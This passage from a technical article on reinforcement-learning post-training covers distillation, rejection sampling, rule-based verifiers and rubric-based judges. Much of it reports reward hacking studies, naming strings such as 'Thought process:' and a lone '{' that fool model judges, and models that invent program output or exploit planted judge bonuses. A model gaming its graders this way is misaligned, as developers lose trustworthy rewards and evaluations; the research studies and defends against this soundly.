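These experiments don't reproduce what DeepSeek did. Grade-school problems are narrow training for a model that can already solve competition problems, and DeepSeek distilled more than ten specialists from many domains. But Wang and colleagues saw the same kind of loss in a smaller trial with the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, so scale alone may not prevent it. Distillation also doesn't always beat mixed RL. In a toy arithmetic task that a tiny network could learn perfectly, distilled students levelled off at 80% to 90% on new combinations of operations, and mixed RL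 overtook them. Because RL uses a checker, it can take a model past an imperfect teacher.

One remedy resembles the third stage of Qwen3. Wang and colleagues added coding prompts for which the original model acted as the teacher, to preserve the student's other abilities. With this addition, a student trained on GSM8K improved from 60.8% to 67.5% on AIME 2025, slightly above the original model. Its GSM8K score fell by only 0.2 points.

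### Harvesting a million traces for a robot model

Distillation hasn't displaced rejection sampling. Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (July 2026) describes a model that interprets images and plans actions for robots, and its training closely follows R1's recipe. Tencent gave the model a cold start on a few tens of thousands of traces, then ran RL on tasks such as pointing to an object or predicting a path. The reward is often partial, so a predicted point, for example, earns more the closer it is to the target.

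Tencent then sampled four traces per query from the RL model and applied three filters. The answer had to score above a task-specific threshold. A language model graded the reasoning for coherence, repetition and agreement with the image. Finally, Tencent favoured queries on which the traces agreed, to remove lucky guesses.

The drawback of this last filter is that lucky guesses and correct answers to hard questions can produce the same level of agreement. A random guess on a question with four options is right 25% of the time, so at least one of four guesses is right with probability 68%. If the rule required three correct traces out of four, only 5% of guessed questions would get through. But a hard question that the model solves a quarter of the time would also get through only 5% of the time, compared with 95% for a question it solves nine times in ten.

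Tencent fine-tuned the pretrained checkpoint on the remaining traces, about a million, together with examples of direct answers. It did not continue from the RL model because that model's outputs had become narrow by the end of RL, and it wanted to avoid carrying this over. The Qwen team continued from its RL model and so kept everything that model had learned in RL, including habits that a restart would lose because they don't appear in the collected traces.

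After this fine-tuning, Tencent used RL to train one specialist on tasks with partial credit, which reward precise and concise answers, and another on right-or-wrong tasks, which tend to need longer reasoning. It then merged the two models' weights, an approach DeepSeek had moved away from. The merged model averaged 65.6% on 38 benchmarks, compared with 61.2% for the best rival of similar size. Because these scores are for finished models, they can't be used to determine how much the harvest contributed.

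### Rejection sampling, RL or both

Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) make a direct comparison in *Zephyrus-R1*, where they train models to analyse weather data. (This isn't the Yu team that compared correct and wrong traces.) The model answers questions such as "What is the minimum surface temperature in Antarctica?" by writing code to query a dataset. A program grades the answer against a reference, giving full credit for numbers within 1% and half credit for those within 5%.

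For rejection sampling, the team sampled traces from each original model and kept those that earned full credit and used the required tool. It kept at most two per question, preferring traces with fewer coding errors, fewer turns and shorter text. The table shows average scores on 125 new questions.

| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 64.8% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 49.8% | 67.5% |
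| RL only | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | 52.1% | 70.8% |

RL alone beat rejection sampling for both models. Fine-tuning before RL helped the larger model a little but held the smaller one back. RL added only 2.3 points to the smaller model's score after fine-tuning, compared with 17.8 points without it.

The preference for tidy traces could be part of the reason. Traces in which the model made a coding error and fixed it were eligible, but error-free traces were usually chosen over them. The smaller model may therefore have been trained on few examples of recovery, and its samples may have become too similar for comparing them to teach it much during RL. In one trace from the RL-only version, the model's first program fails because of an indexing mistake. The model reads the error message, corrects the line and reaches the right answer.

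The results are too noisy to settle the question of order. With 125 questions and four attempts at each, the standard error of a score is roughly 2 to 4 points, about as large as the larger model's gain from combining the methods. Yu and colleagues trained each version once and picked the best checkpoints using the same 125 questions. They also sampled before any RL, so the experiment is better evidence about the choice of a cold start than about DeepSeek and Tencent's practice of sampling training data from an RL checkpoint.

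The team started a second round of RL from the best version of each model, training it to write full weather reports with language models as judges. The smaller model's average score rose from 34.7% to 43.8%, compared with 42.3% for a copy that skipped the first round. The larger one reached 57.1% with the first round and 55.8% without it. The first round, which used checkable questions, made a clearer difference to how reliably the smaller model used its tools. With that round, 2.4% of its attempts to run code failed to return a valid result, compared with 21.5% for the copy that skipped it.

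## Judges that see the answer and still accept nonsense

Rule-based verifiers can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. For example, if the reference answer to a geometry problem is π/4, a verifier may reject 45°, which is the same angle. Model judges that see the reference answer can recognize such matches, but many also accept responses that contain no answer.

### How often rules reject correct answers

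*From Accuracy to Robustness* tests three popular rule-based verifiers on responses from DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o labeled each response as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. The table shows the share of correct responses that each verifier rejected.

| Verifier | MATH | Skywork-OR1 (harder mathematics) | WebInstruct-Verified (general science) |
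|---|---|---|---|
| VERL, mostly string matching | 8% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math, parses formulas | 5% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face, parses formulas | 5% | 12% | 53% |

At least 98% of the answers these verifiers accepted were correct, so nearly all their errors were false negatives. False negatives also become more common as models improve, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to match. The rate also depends on how the verifier is configured. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted from 54% to 95% of the same set of correct rewritten answers.

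False rejections harm RL most when an awkward reference answer makes the verifier reject every correct response in a group, because GRPO then gets no learning signal from that group.

The usual remedy is a hybrid in which a model judge checks only the responses that the rules reject. On DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, adding a judge with 1.5 billion parameters cut the share of correct answers wrongly rejected from 6.5% to 3.2%. With this hybrid as the reward, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer. For general science, a hybrid with a different judge raised the GPQA Diamond score from 41.4% to 45.0%. *TinyV* (2025) describes a small judge for this purpose, trained on 638,000 labelled answers.

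### A judge that rewards "Thought process:"

Model judges have the opposite weakness. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered it when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B with RL on 30,000 questions, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge each response against the reference answer. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained model's responses were just the words "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90% of the model's responses correct.

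Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten such strings, including a single colon, across five sets of questions. They prompted the general-purpose models to compare only the final answer with the reference and to reject anything unclear or incomplete. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted the strings. The last column gives the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of ordinary answer checking.

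| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst string and question set | VerifyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired judge) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

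Accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor predictor of this flaw. Qwen2.5-72B and the repaired judge differ by only 0.2 points on VerifyBench but by 67 points on the strings. Ordinary test sets contain real attempts at the problem, so they rarely include a response that is just a colon.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined good accuracy with fairly few false positives, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more nonsense. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. Consistent with this explanation, removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 88% to zero on GSM8K. The rate fell only from 62% to 50% on open-ended questions, where a judge often needs the question to compare the answers.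 Asking for reasoning and taking a majority vote of five verdicts didn't reliably help, and it raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall false-positive rate from 13% to 40%.

Leaving out the question isn't a reliable fix, even in mathematics. Lyu and colleagues left the question out of the prompt and told the judge to reject nonsense. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-7B accepted a lone "{" on 69% of problems, and Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted it on 85%. Qwen3.8-27B, also released in 2026, accepted each of the 14 strings they tried on at most 1.5% of problems.

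Zhao and colleagues addressed the flaw by training a judge on examples of it. They started with 160,000 graded responses, then had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 of the questions and kept only the first sentence of each solution. In that sentence, GPT-4o-mini typically writes that it will begin by identifying some quantity. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as incorrect and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The resulting judge rejected nearly all the test strings, including punctuation, although none of them had appeared in its training data. However, the tests used only fixed strings, and RL could turn up others that the judge accepts.

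Judges that give a verdict without writing out reasoning first may be safer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that xVerify, a judge of this kind, accepted almost none of the nonsense, and that RL against it showed no hacking. The same team fine-tuned another judge to reason about its verdicts. This made it more accurate on ordinary answers, but it failed after about 450 steps of RL, when the model being trained began to write "{" or long gibberish. Using this judge in a hybrid did not help, because the rules reject "{" and the decision then goes to the judge.

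### Predicting the first flaw that RL exploits

The judge that failed had been fine-tuned from another model, which accepted plenty of nonsense too but wasn't exploited in the team's RL runs. A list of what a judge accepts is therefore not enough to predict what will happen in training. Lyu and colleagues point out that RL can reinforce a flaw only if the model in training actually produces the string. They define a string's exposure as the number of rewarded copies to expect in the first training step:

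$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times f.$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step (256 in their runs), $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting model's responses that match the pattern, and $f$ is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it.

They measured $f$ for 14 patterns by giving each judge the same 471 problems, and $\hat{p}$ by drawing 4,000 samples from the starting model. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO in 36 runs against seven judges. A hidden program checked whether the answers were correct, but its results did not affect the reward. They counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong responses that used it and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

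Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest frequency in 2. These runs started from only three checkpoints, so they are not 12 independent tests. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more, each from its own checkpoint, using pairs of patterns that exposure and one of the simpler measures ranked in opposite orders. In all six, the pattern with the higher exposure was exploited first. The figures for one of these runs, which used Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, are as follows.

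| String | Share of responses | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 |

The model exploited "{" first, from step 40, although the false-positive rate alone would point to "Thought process:". It began exploiting "Thought process:" at step 50, and that string had replaced "{" by the end of the run. Exposure doesn't predict this second stage. Once "{" fills most of a group, the judge accepts the average response in that group about 69% of the time, so only a string that it accepts more often can still gain.

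Exposure may also explain why the two related judges differed. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. In Lyu and colleagues' runs on hard problems, models trained from all three starting checkpoints exploited the fine-tuned judge, but only one exploited the original.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws to get these results. Among 174,760 responses from the original model, only 19 matched any of the patterns, and three control runs without planted strings showed no exploitation in 300 steps. In a short fine-tuning stage, they replaced about a quarter of the examples with the strings for the main runs, and 3% to 3.8% for the six later runs. The experiments therefore show which flaw a model is likely to exploit first, but not how often ordinary training leads to exploitation.

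Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed even though nobody had planted anything in the samples. One possible reason is that "Thought process:" is a natural way to begin a solution, so a model may produce it alone when a response stops early. A lone "{" would not get into the samples this way.

### Why exploitation came only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues trained on two pools of problems. The original model solved about 17% of the hard pool and 76% of the easy pool. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the pool, seven showed exploitation only on the hard pool, and none showed it only on the easy pool.

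The GRPO advantage explains most of this. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight responses. The mean reward is $q$, and the squared deviations add up to $8q(1-q)$, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. An accepted response therefore has the advantage

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}}=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

When one response in eight is accepted, its advantage is 2.47. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard prompts, which gave each accepted response an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy prompts they accepted 61% to 67%, for an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8.

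The difference is larger once rejections count as well. A string that the judge accepts with probability $f$ has an average advantage of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{7}{8}}\;\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

For "{" with $f=0.69$, the average advantage is about 1.10 on hard prompts with $q=0.21$, but only 0.10 on easy prompts with $q=0.64$. On an easy problem, an honest attempt earns the reward almost as often as the exploit does, so training reinforces the exploit only weakly. If the judge accepted the string on 60% of problems, its average advantage on those easy prompts would be negative and training would suppress the string.

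The two pools also drew on different sources of problems, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Still, the calculation suggests that the common practice of choosing hard problems carries a risk. The Qwen3 team, for example, chose the hardest problems its model could still learn from. It checked the answers with rules, but with a flawed model judge, the same choice would make exploiting the judge more rewarding.

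### How much random error RL tolerates

If grading errors are random, RL can tolerate many of them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that they slow learning but don't change the level the model eventually reaches, as long as $J$, which is 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, is above zero. At zero the model makes no systematic progress, and below zero it gets worse. Experiments on Python problems broadly supported this, but slower learning still leaves the model worse off when training stops at a fixed point. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, at $J=0.3$ the model's final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

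Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python tasks with deliberately corrupted test results. In their main experiment, they picked whole groups of responses at random and inverted their results, so passes became failures and failures became passes. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% reached with clean rewards. At 30% it was 2 points lower, and at 40% it dropped sharply. There were only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting, so the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

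This kind of error is unusually mild. Inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

At $p=0.2$, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. Errors in judging single responses do more harm than inverting whole groups because they change which responses in a group look best. Suppose one response in a group of eight is correct and each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong. All eight verdicts are right $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ of the time, whereas inverting whole groups at the same rate leaves 90% of groups intact. In the experiment, 10% errors in single responses lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while inverting 10% of whole groups lowered it to 89.1%.

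Tolerance of wrong rewards also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions inverted, only 4 points below clean training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% inverted, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so no response could reliably earn a false reward. They note that this doesn't represent a judge that keeps making the same mistakes. They also replaced the tests with a model that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then fell to 65.2% while the reward kept rising, which is typical of reward hacking. Each result comes from a single run.

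### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

As long as $J$ is positive, a correct response still gets a higher average reward than any wrong one when the judge's errors are random. When the errors are systematic, one kind of wrong response can get a much higher average reward than a real attempt at the problem. If a model solves a problem 17% of the time and the judge accepts a particular string 69% of the time, outputting that string gets about four times as much reward on average as trying to solve the problem.

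The overall false-positive rate can hide this. If one wrong response in a thousand is such a string, it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the judge's initial false-positive rate. As training makes the string more common, the rate climbs towards 69%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, isolated the effect by adding faults to a perfect checker for sums with decimals. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

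| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors, up to 50% of correct answers rejected | Slower learning, similar final score |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning, similar final score |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Score stops rising early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Score stops rising early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapse to almost zero |

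The format fault did little lasting harm because the model could switch to another format and get correct rewards again. The "python" word fault did more harm than the "Certainly" one. A response that begins with "Certainly" can still continue with ordinary arithmetic, but with "python" the model learned to write a program and then invent its output, so each reward strengthened a habit that produced wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

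A lower error rate can even do more damage. Egashira and colleagues found that accepting near misses on both sides of the correct answer only made the score level off, while an uneven margin that accepted fewer wrong answers could cause collapse. This is probably because the uneven margin rewards aiming to one side of the correct answer, while an even one still rewards aiming at it.

Together, these experiments explain most of the apparent conflict between findings on imperfect verifiers. Training can still work when a verifier makes random errors at a rate of 20% or more, but a flaw that affects hardly any responses at the start can ruin a run if the model can learn to exploit it.

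### The same flaw in a one-time harvest

In a one-time harvest, the model has no chance to adapt to the judge. If a judge accepts a share $q$ of all responses, the share of the harvest made up of a given string is

$$\frac{\hat{p}\,f}{q}.$$

Lyu and colleagues trained only with RL, but we can use their measurements to estimate what rejection sampling would keep. In the run with "{" and "Thought process:", the judge accepted about 21.5% of the starting model's responses. Of those accepted responses, $0.0246 \times 0.69 / 0.215 = 7.9\%$ would be "{" and 2.6% would be "Thought process:", so about a tenth would be worthless. Drawing more samples wouldn't change these shares. In RL against the same judge, "{" was already spreading after 40 steps.

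The model in that example had learned the strings from planted data. Of the original model's 174,760 responses, 19 matched any pattern. Even if a judge accepted all 19 and only a fifth of responses overall, they would make up about one in 1,800 accepted traces.

Rejection-sampled data is also easier to clean, because the developer can inspect the accepted traces before training. A rule that requires some working and a final answer would remove both strings. Blocking a string during RL is less effective because the model can switch to another. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the exploited string blocked, the model exploited a different one, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

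DeepSeek used V3 in this safer way, to filter responses rather than reward them. But Qwen3's last RL stage used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as one source of reward, the same model that was the judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run.

The danger returns if the model is trained with RL against the same judge after the harvest. Lyu and colleagues planted "{" in only 2% of the fine-tuning examples, and the model still learned to exploit it. The estimated harvest contains almost four times that share. Khalifa and colleagues similarly found that, with unit tests, a harvest with 1.2% hacks led to widespread hacking once RL began.

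Wrong solutions that the judge accepts are harder to remove from a harvest than nonsense strings, because they look like real solutions. In the hybrid tests on DeepScaleR, about 30% of the responses that the 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted after an initial rejection were wrong. These wrong responses made up only about 1% of everything the hybrid accepted, though probably more on hard problems. A harvest also loses false negatives, the correct traces that the verifier rejects, whereas a model in RL can learn to write answers in a form the verifier recognises. The developer can send rejected traces to a second judge to recover correct ones, but will also accept some wrong ones.

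## Judging tasks that have no answer key: from preference models to rubrics

The judges in those experiments could compare each response with a reference answer. A poem, a piece of advice or a refusal of a dangerous request has no such answer, so the developer first has to decide what counts as good. For R1, DeepSeek used a model trained on comparisons between responses to judge this. Many later developers write criteria for each prompt instead, and some have a model grade its own responses.

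### R1's helpfulness and safety models

For the general prompts in R1's last RL stage, DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward on V3's preferences. V3 scored two candidate responses to each question against each other. Judges often favour a response because of its position, so DeepSeek ran each comparison four times with the responses in random order and averaged the scores. This doesn't fully cancel the bias, since four random orderings put the same response first every time in one case out of eight. DeepSeek also dropped pairs whose scores differed by 1 or less, which removes many close comparisons that a small bias could decide. It kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. The final dataset had 66,000 pairs.

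DeepSeek used the pairs to train a reward model, a network like R1 that outputs a score instead of text. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the usual loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the model gives that preference a probability of $\sigma(2) \approx 88\%$. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change this probability, so a score has meaning only relative to other responses to the same prompt. This suits GRPO, which also compares responses within a prompt.

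The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and it scores each response individually. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, every general prompt belongs to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and only the matching model scores the response. A refusal can therefore get a full score on a safety prompt no matter how unhelpful it is.

When DeepSeek trained against the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while the score on Codeforces programming problems fell, so it used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. DeepSeek interprets the decline as reward hacking, but the evidence is indirect. Training on chat prompts could also have weakened the model's programming, even if the reward wasn't flawed. DeepSeek's account includes no examples or human ratings of the high-scoring responses.

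The same stage added 25 points to R1's score on AlpacaEval. Part of that gain may come from V3 and the benchmark's GPT-4 judge favoring the same kinds of answers.

### Writing the criteria down

A reward model's score doesn't show why one response beat another. Teachers have long used rubrics to make such reasons explicit, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews how AI developers adopted them. Some rubrics grade several qualities on a scale, while others consist of yes-or-no checks, which suit RL because a program can add up the results.

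Judges also seem to handle yes-or-no checks better than ratings on a scale. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on whether a response was factually accurate, but only 38% to 58% of the time on qualities rated on several levels, such as helpfulness. Some of this gap is unavoidable because a scale offers more wrong choices. On the scaled qualities, the judge was within one level of the reference at least 85% of the time.

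Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such checks into a reward for medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o or o3-mini wrote a rubric for each question, usually with seven or eight criteria. Each criterion had to make sense on its own, so that a judge could check it without specialist knowledge. The model writing the rubric had access to a reference answer, so these tasks did have an answer key of a kind, and the judge received the content of that answer as a list of criteria.

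Every criterion also has a label, which Gunjal and colleagues converted into a weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall to avoid. If $c_j$ is 1 when a response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

One question in the dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severe acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood. The reference answer is about 150 mEq (milliequivalents, a measure of the amount of a substance), well below the 780 mEq that would correct the whole deficit. The table adapts four of the rubric's criteria. Suppose response A gives the right dose and explains it briefly, while response B recommends 400 mEq but discusses the risks at length.

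| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours (essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction should be partial (important) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Notes that the test results indicate severe acidosis (optional) | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Warns about correcting too fast (pitfall) | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | 2.9 in total | 1.7/2.9 = 0.59 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 |

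Response B scores higher than A despite giving the wrong dose, so GRPO would make B more likely and A less likely. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. That judge could mark B down heavily for the dose. This version worked better overall, but its rating is harder to audit than a sum.

A stricter formula can also fix the problem. For questions about images, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion. Response B would then score zero. But if every response in a group fails an essential criterion, the model learns nothing from that group.

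The wording of a criterion also affects the reward. Gunjal and colleagues intended each pitfall to describe avoiding a mistake, as in the table. But the pitfall they print for this question describes a response that fails to mention the risk, with a weight of −1. If the judge marked that criterion as met and the formula added 0.9, the response would earn a higher reward for leaving out the warning.

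### What rubrics added to simpler judges

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their main experiments, the best rubric method beat a judge that simply rated each response from 1 to 10, by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond. HealthBench consists of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Another experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing.

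| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge rates each response | 23.9% |
| RL, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| RL, model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement over plain rating came from the reference answer, which added 7.8 points when it was given directly to the judge. Turning it into a rubric added another 4.2 points. A rubric written without a reference answer did about as well as giving the judge the reference answer.

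The labels made less difference than the worked example suggests. A model trained without them scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for one trained with the full rubric, and removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a response will contain.

The HealthBench results have a serious weakness, because GPT-4o-mini graded the test responses as well as the training ones. A model that had learned to exploit this judge would have scored well on the test. GPQA, where the gain was smaller, doesn't have this problem because its questions are multiple-choice.

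### How models exploit a rubric judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this concern with a separate panel of three stronger models. They first found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using rewards from each judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

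| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The judge's errors might increase somewhat without any exploitation. If a model learns the easy criteria first, it will later earn credit on harder ones, where the judge is more likely to be wrong. But the same should then have happened with GPT-OSS-120B. HealthBench scores also suggest that the weaker judge harmed training. The model trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained against the stronger judge kept improving and reached 31.6%.

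Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the response met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response had only implied or had left out. In the rest, the judge accepted a related idea instead of the exact one. On the bicarbonate question, for example, a judge might accept any sensible discussion of dosage as a recommendation of 150 mEq.

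The time it takes a model to discover such a weakness varies widely. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in a judge to time how long discovery took. One judge scored Qwen3-4B's responses normally. A second checked for a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words, and added 0.5 to the reward when it found one. A response worth 0.3 that had the feature could therefore beat one worth 0.7 that lacked it.

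The model exploited the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. Within each of the two datasets, it first exploited the features that were most disproportionately common in good responses, compared with poor ones, during the first 60 steps. This is probably because ordinary improvement also made those features more common. A feature's association with quality therefore seems to matter, as well as the exposure that Lyu and colleagues measured.

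The harm depended on which feature earned the bonus. The original model scored 42.8% on HealthBench, and normal rubric training raised this to 47.4%. Training with a bonus for self-praise gave 36.1%, which is worse than the original model. Training with a bonus for particular words gave 44.4%, a smaller improvement than normal training.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model in medicine against the stronger judge, then had their panel compare its responses with those it gave before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

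The panel also rated the responses on scales from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. These changes match the rubrics, in which about 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something and only 9% to criteria about being correct or leaving something out.

The four criteria in the bicarbonate example all reward including something. A response could meet every one and then recommend a dangerous second drug without losing a point. A developer can penalize this by adding a criterion with a negative weight. In Rao and Callison-Burch's formula, penalties reduce the numerator but not the denominator, so a penalty of 1.0 would lower an otherwise perfect response from 1 to $(2.9-1.0)/2.9 \approx 0.66$. But somebody has to anticipate the mistake, and no rubric can list every possible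 one.

The panel consisted of language models, so its preference for the original responses doesn't prove that a doctor would agree. It is still a reason to read HealthBench gains cautiously, including those of Gunjal and colleagues. Another reason is that about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's criteria rewards including something, so longer answers can score higher even as they become less accurate.

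### Changing the criteria during training

One response to hacking is to keep changing what the judge rewards. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade test responses every 20 steps. In medicine, the score given by Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score given by GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score given by Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

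The remedy was to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. All responses in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. No single trick then raises the score every time. Near-duplicate criteria, such as "clear" and "well organized", are common in rubrics and weaken this effect. If each is dropped independently half the time, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. A variant therefore drops similar criteria together.

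Dropping half the criteria raised Claude's average score over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. This slowed the decline, but the science score still fell 16 points from its peak. Stopping training near step 200, when every version scored between 67% and 70%, would have worked better.

Finding that moment normally requires a second, better judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues used a signal from the trained model itself. They sampled responses with the rubric in the model's prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses became under the model when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks while the model is learning to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

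*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the criteria on a schedule, adding one every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest. The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training, here Qwen3-4B. It compares every pair of responses in a group on each criterion, and a response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. For a group of eight, that takes 28 comparisons per criterion.

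The method relies on judging being easier than writing. Motwani and colleagues checked this by having the untrained model choose the best of several of its own stories. The chosen stories were better on average than single attempts. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time, which is stronger evidence than the other results here, which language models graded. With a fixed rubric and ordinary scores, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but story quality did not consistently improve.

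Rewards based on comparisons can't reach a ceiling in this way. Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half. The reward curve therefore can't show whether the stories are getting better or worse, so the developer has to rely on outside readers to judge that.

### Models that grade themselves

A frozen judge may become less useful as the model outgrows it. Two large Chinese models use judges that continue to learn.

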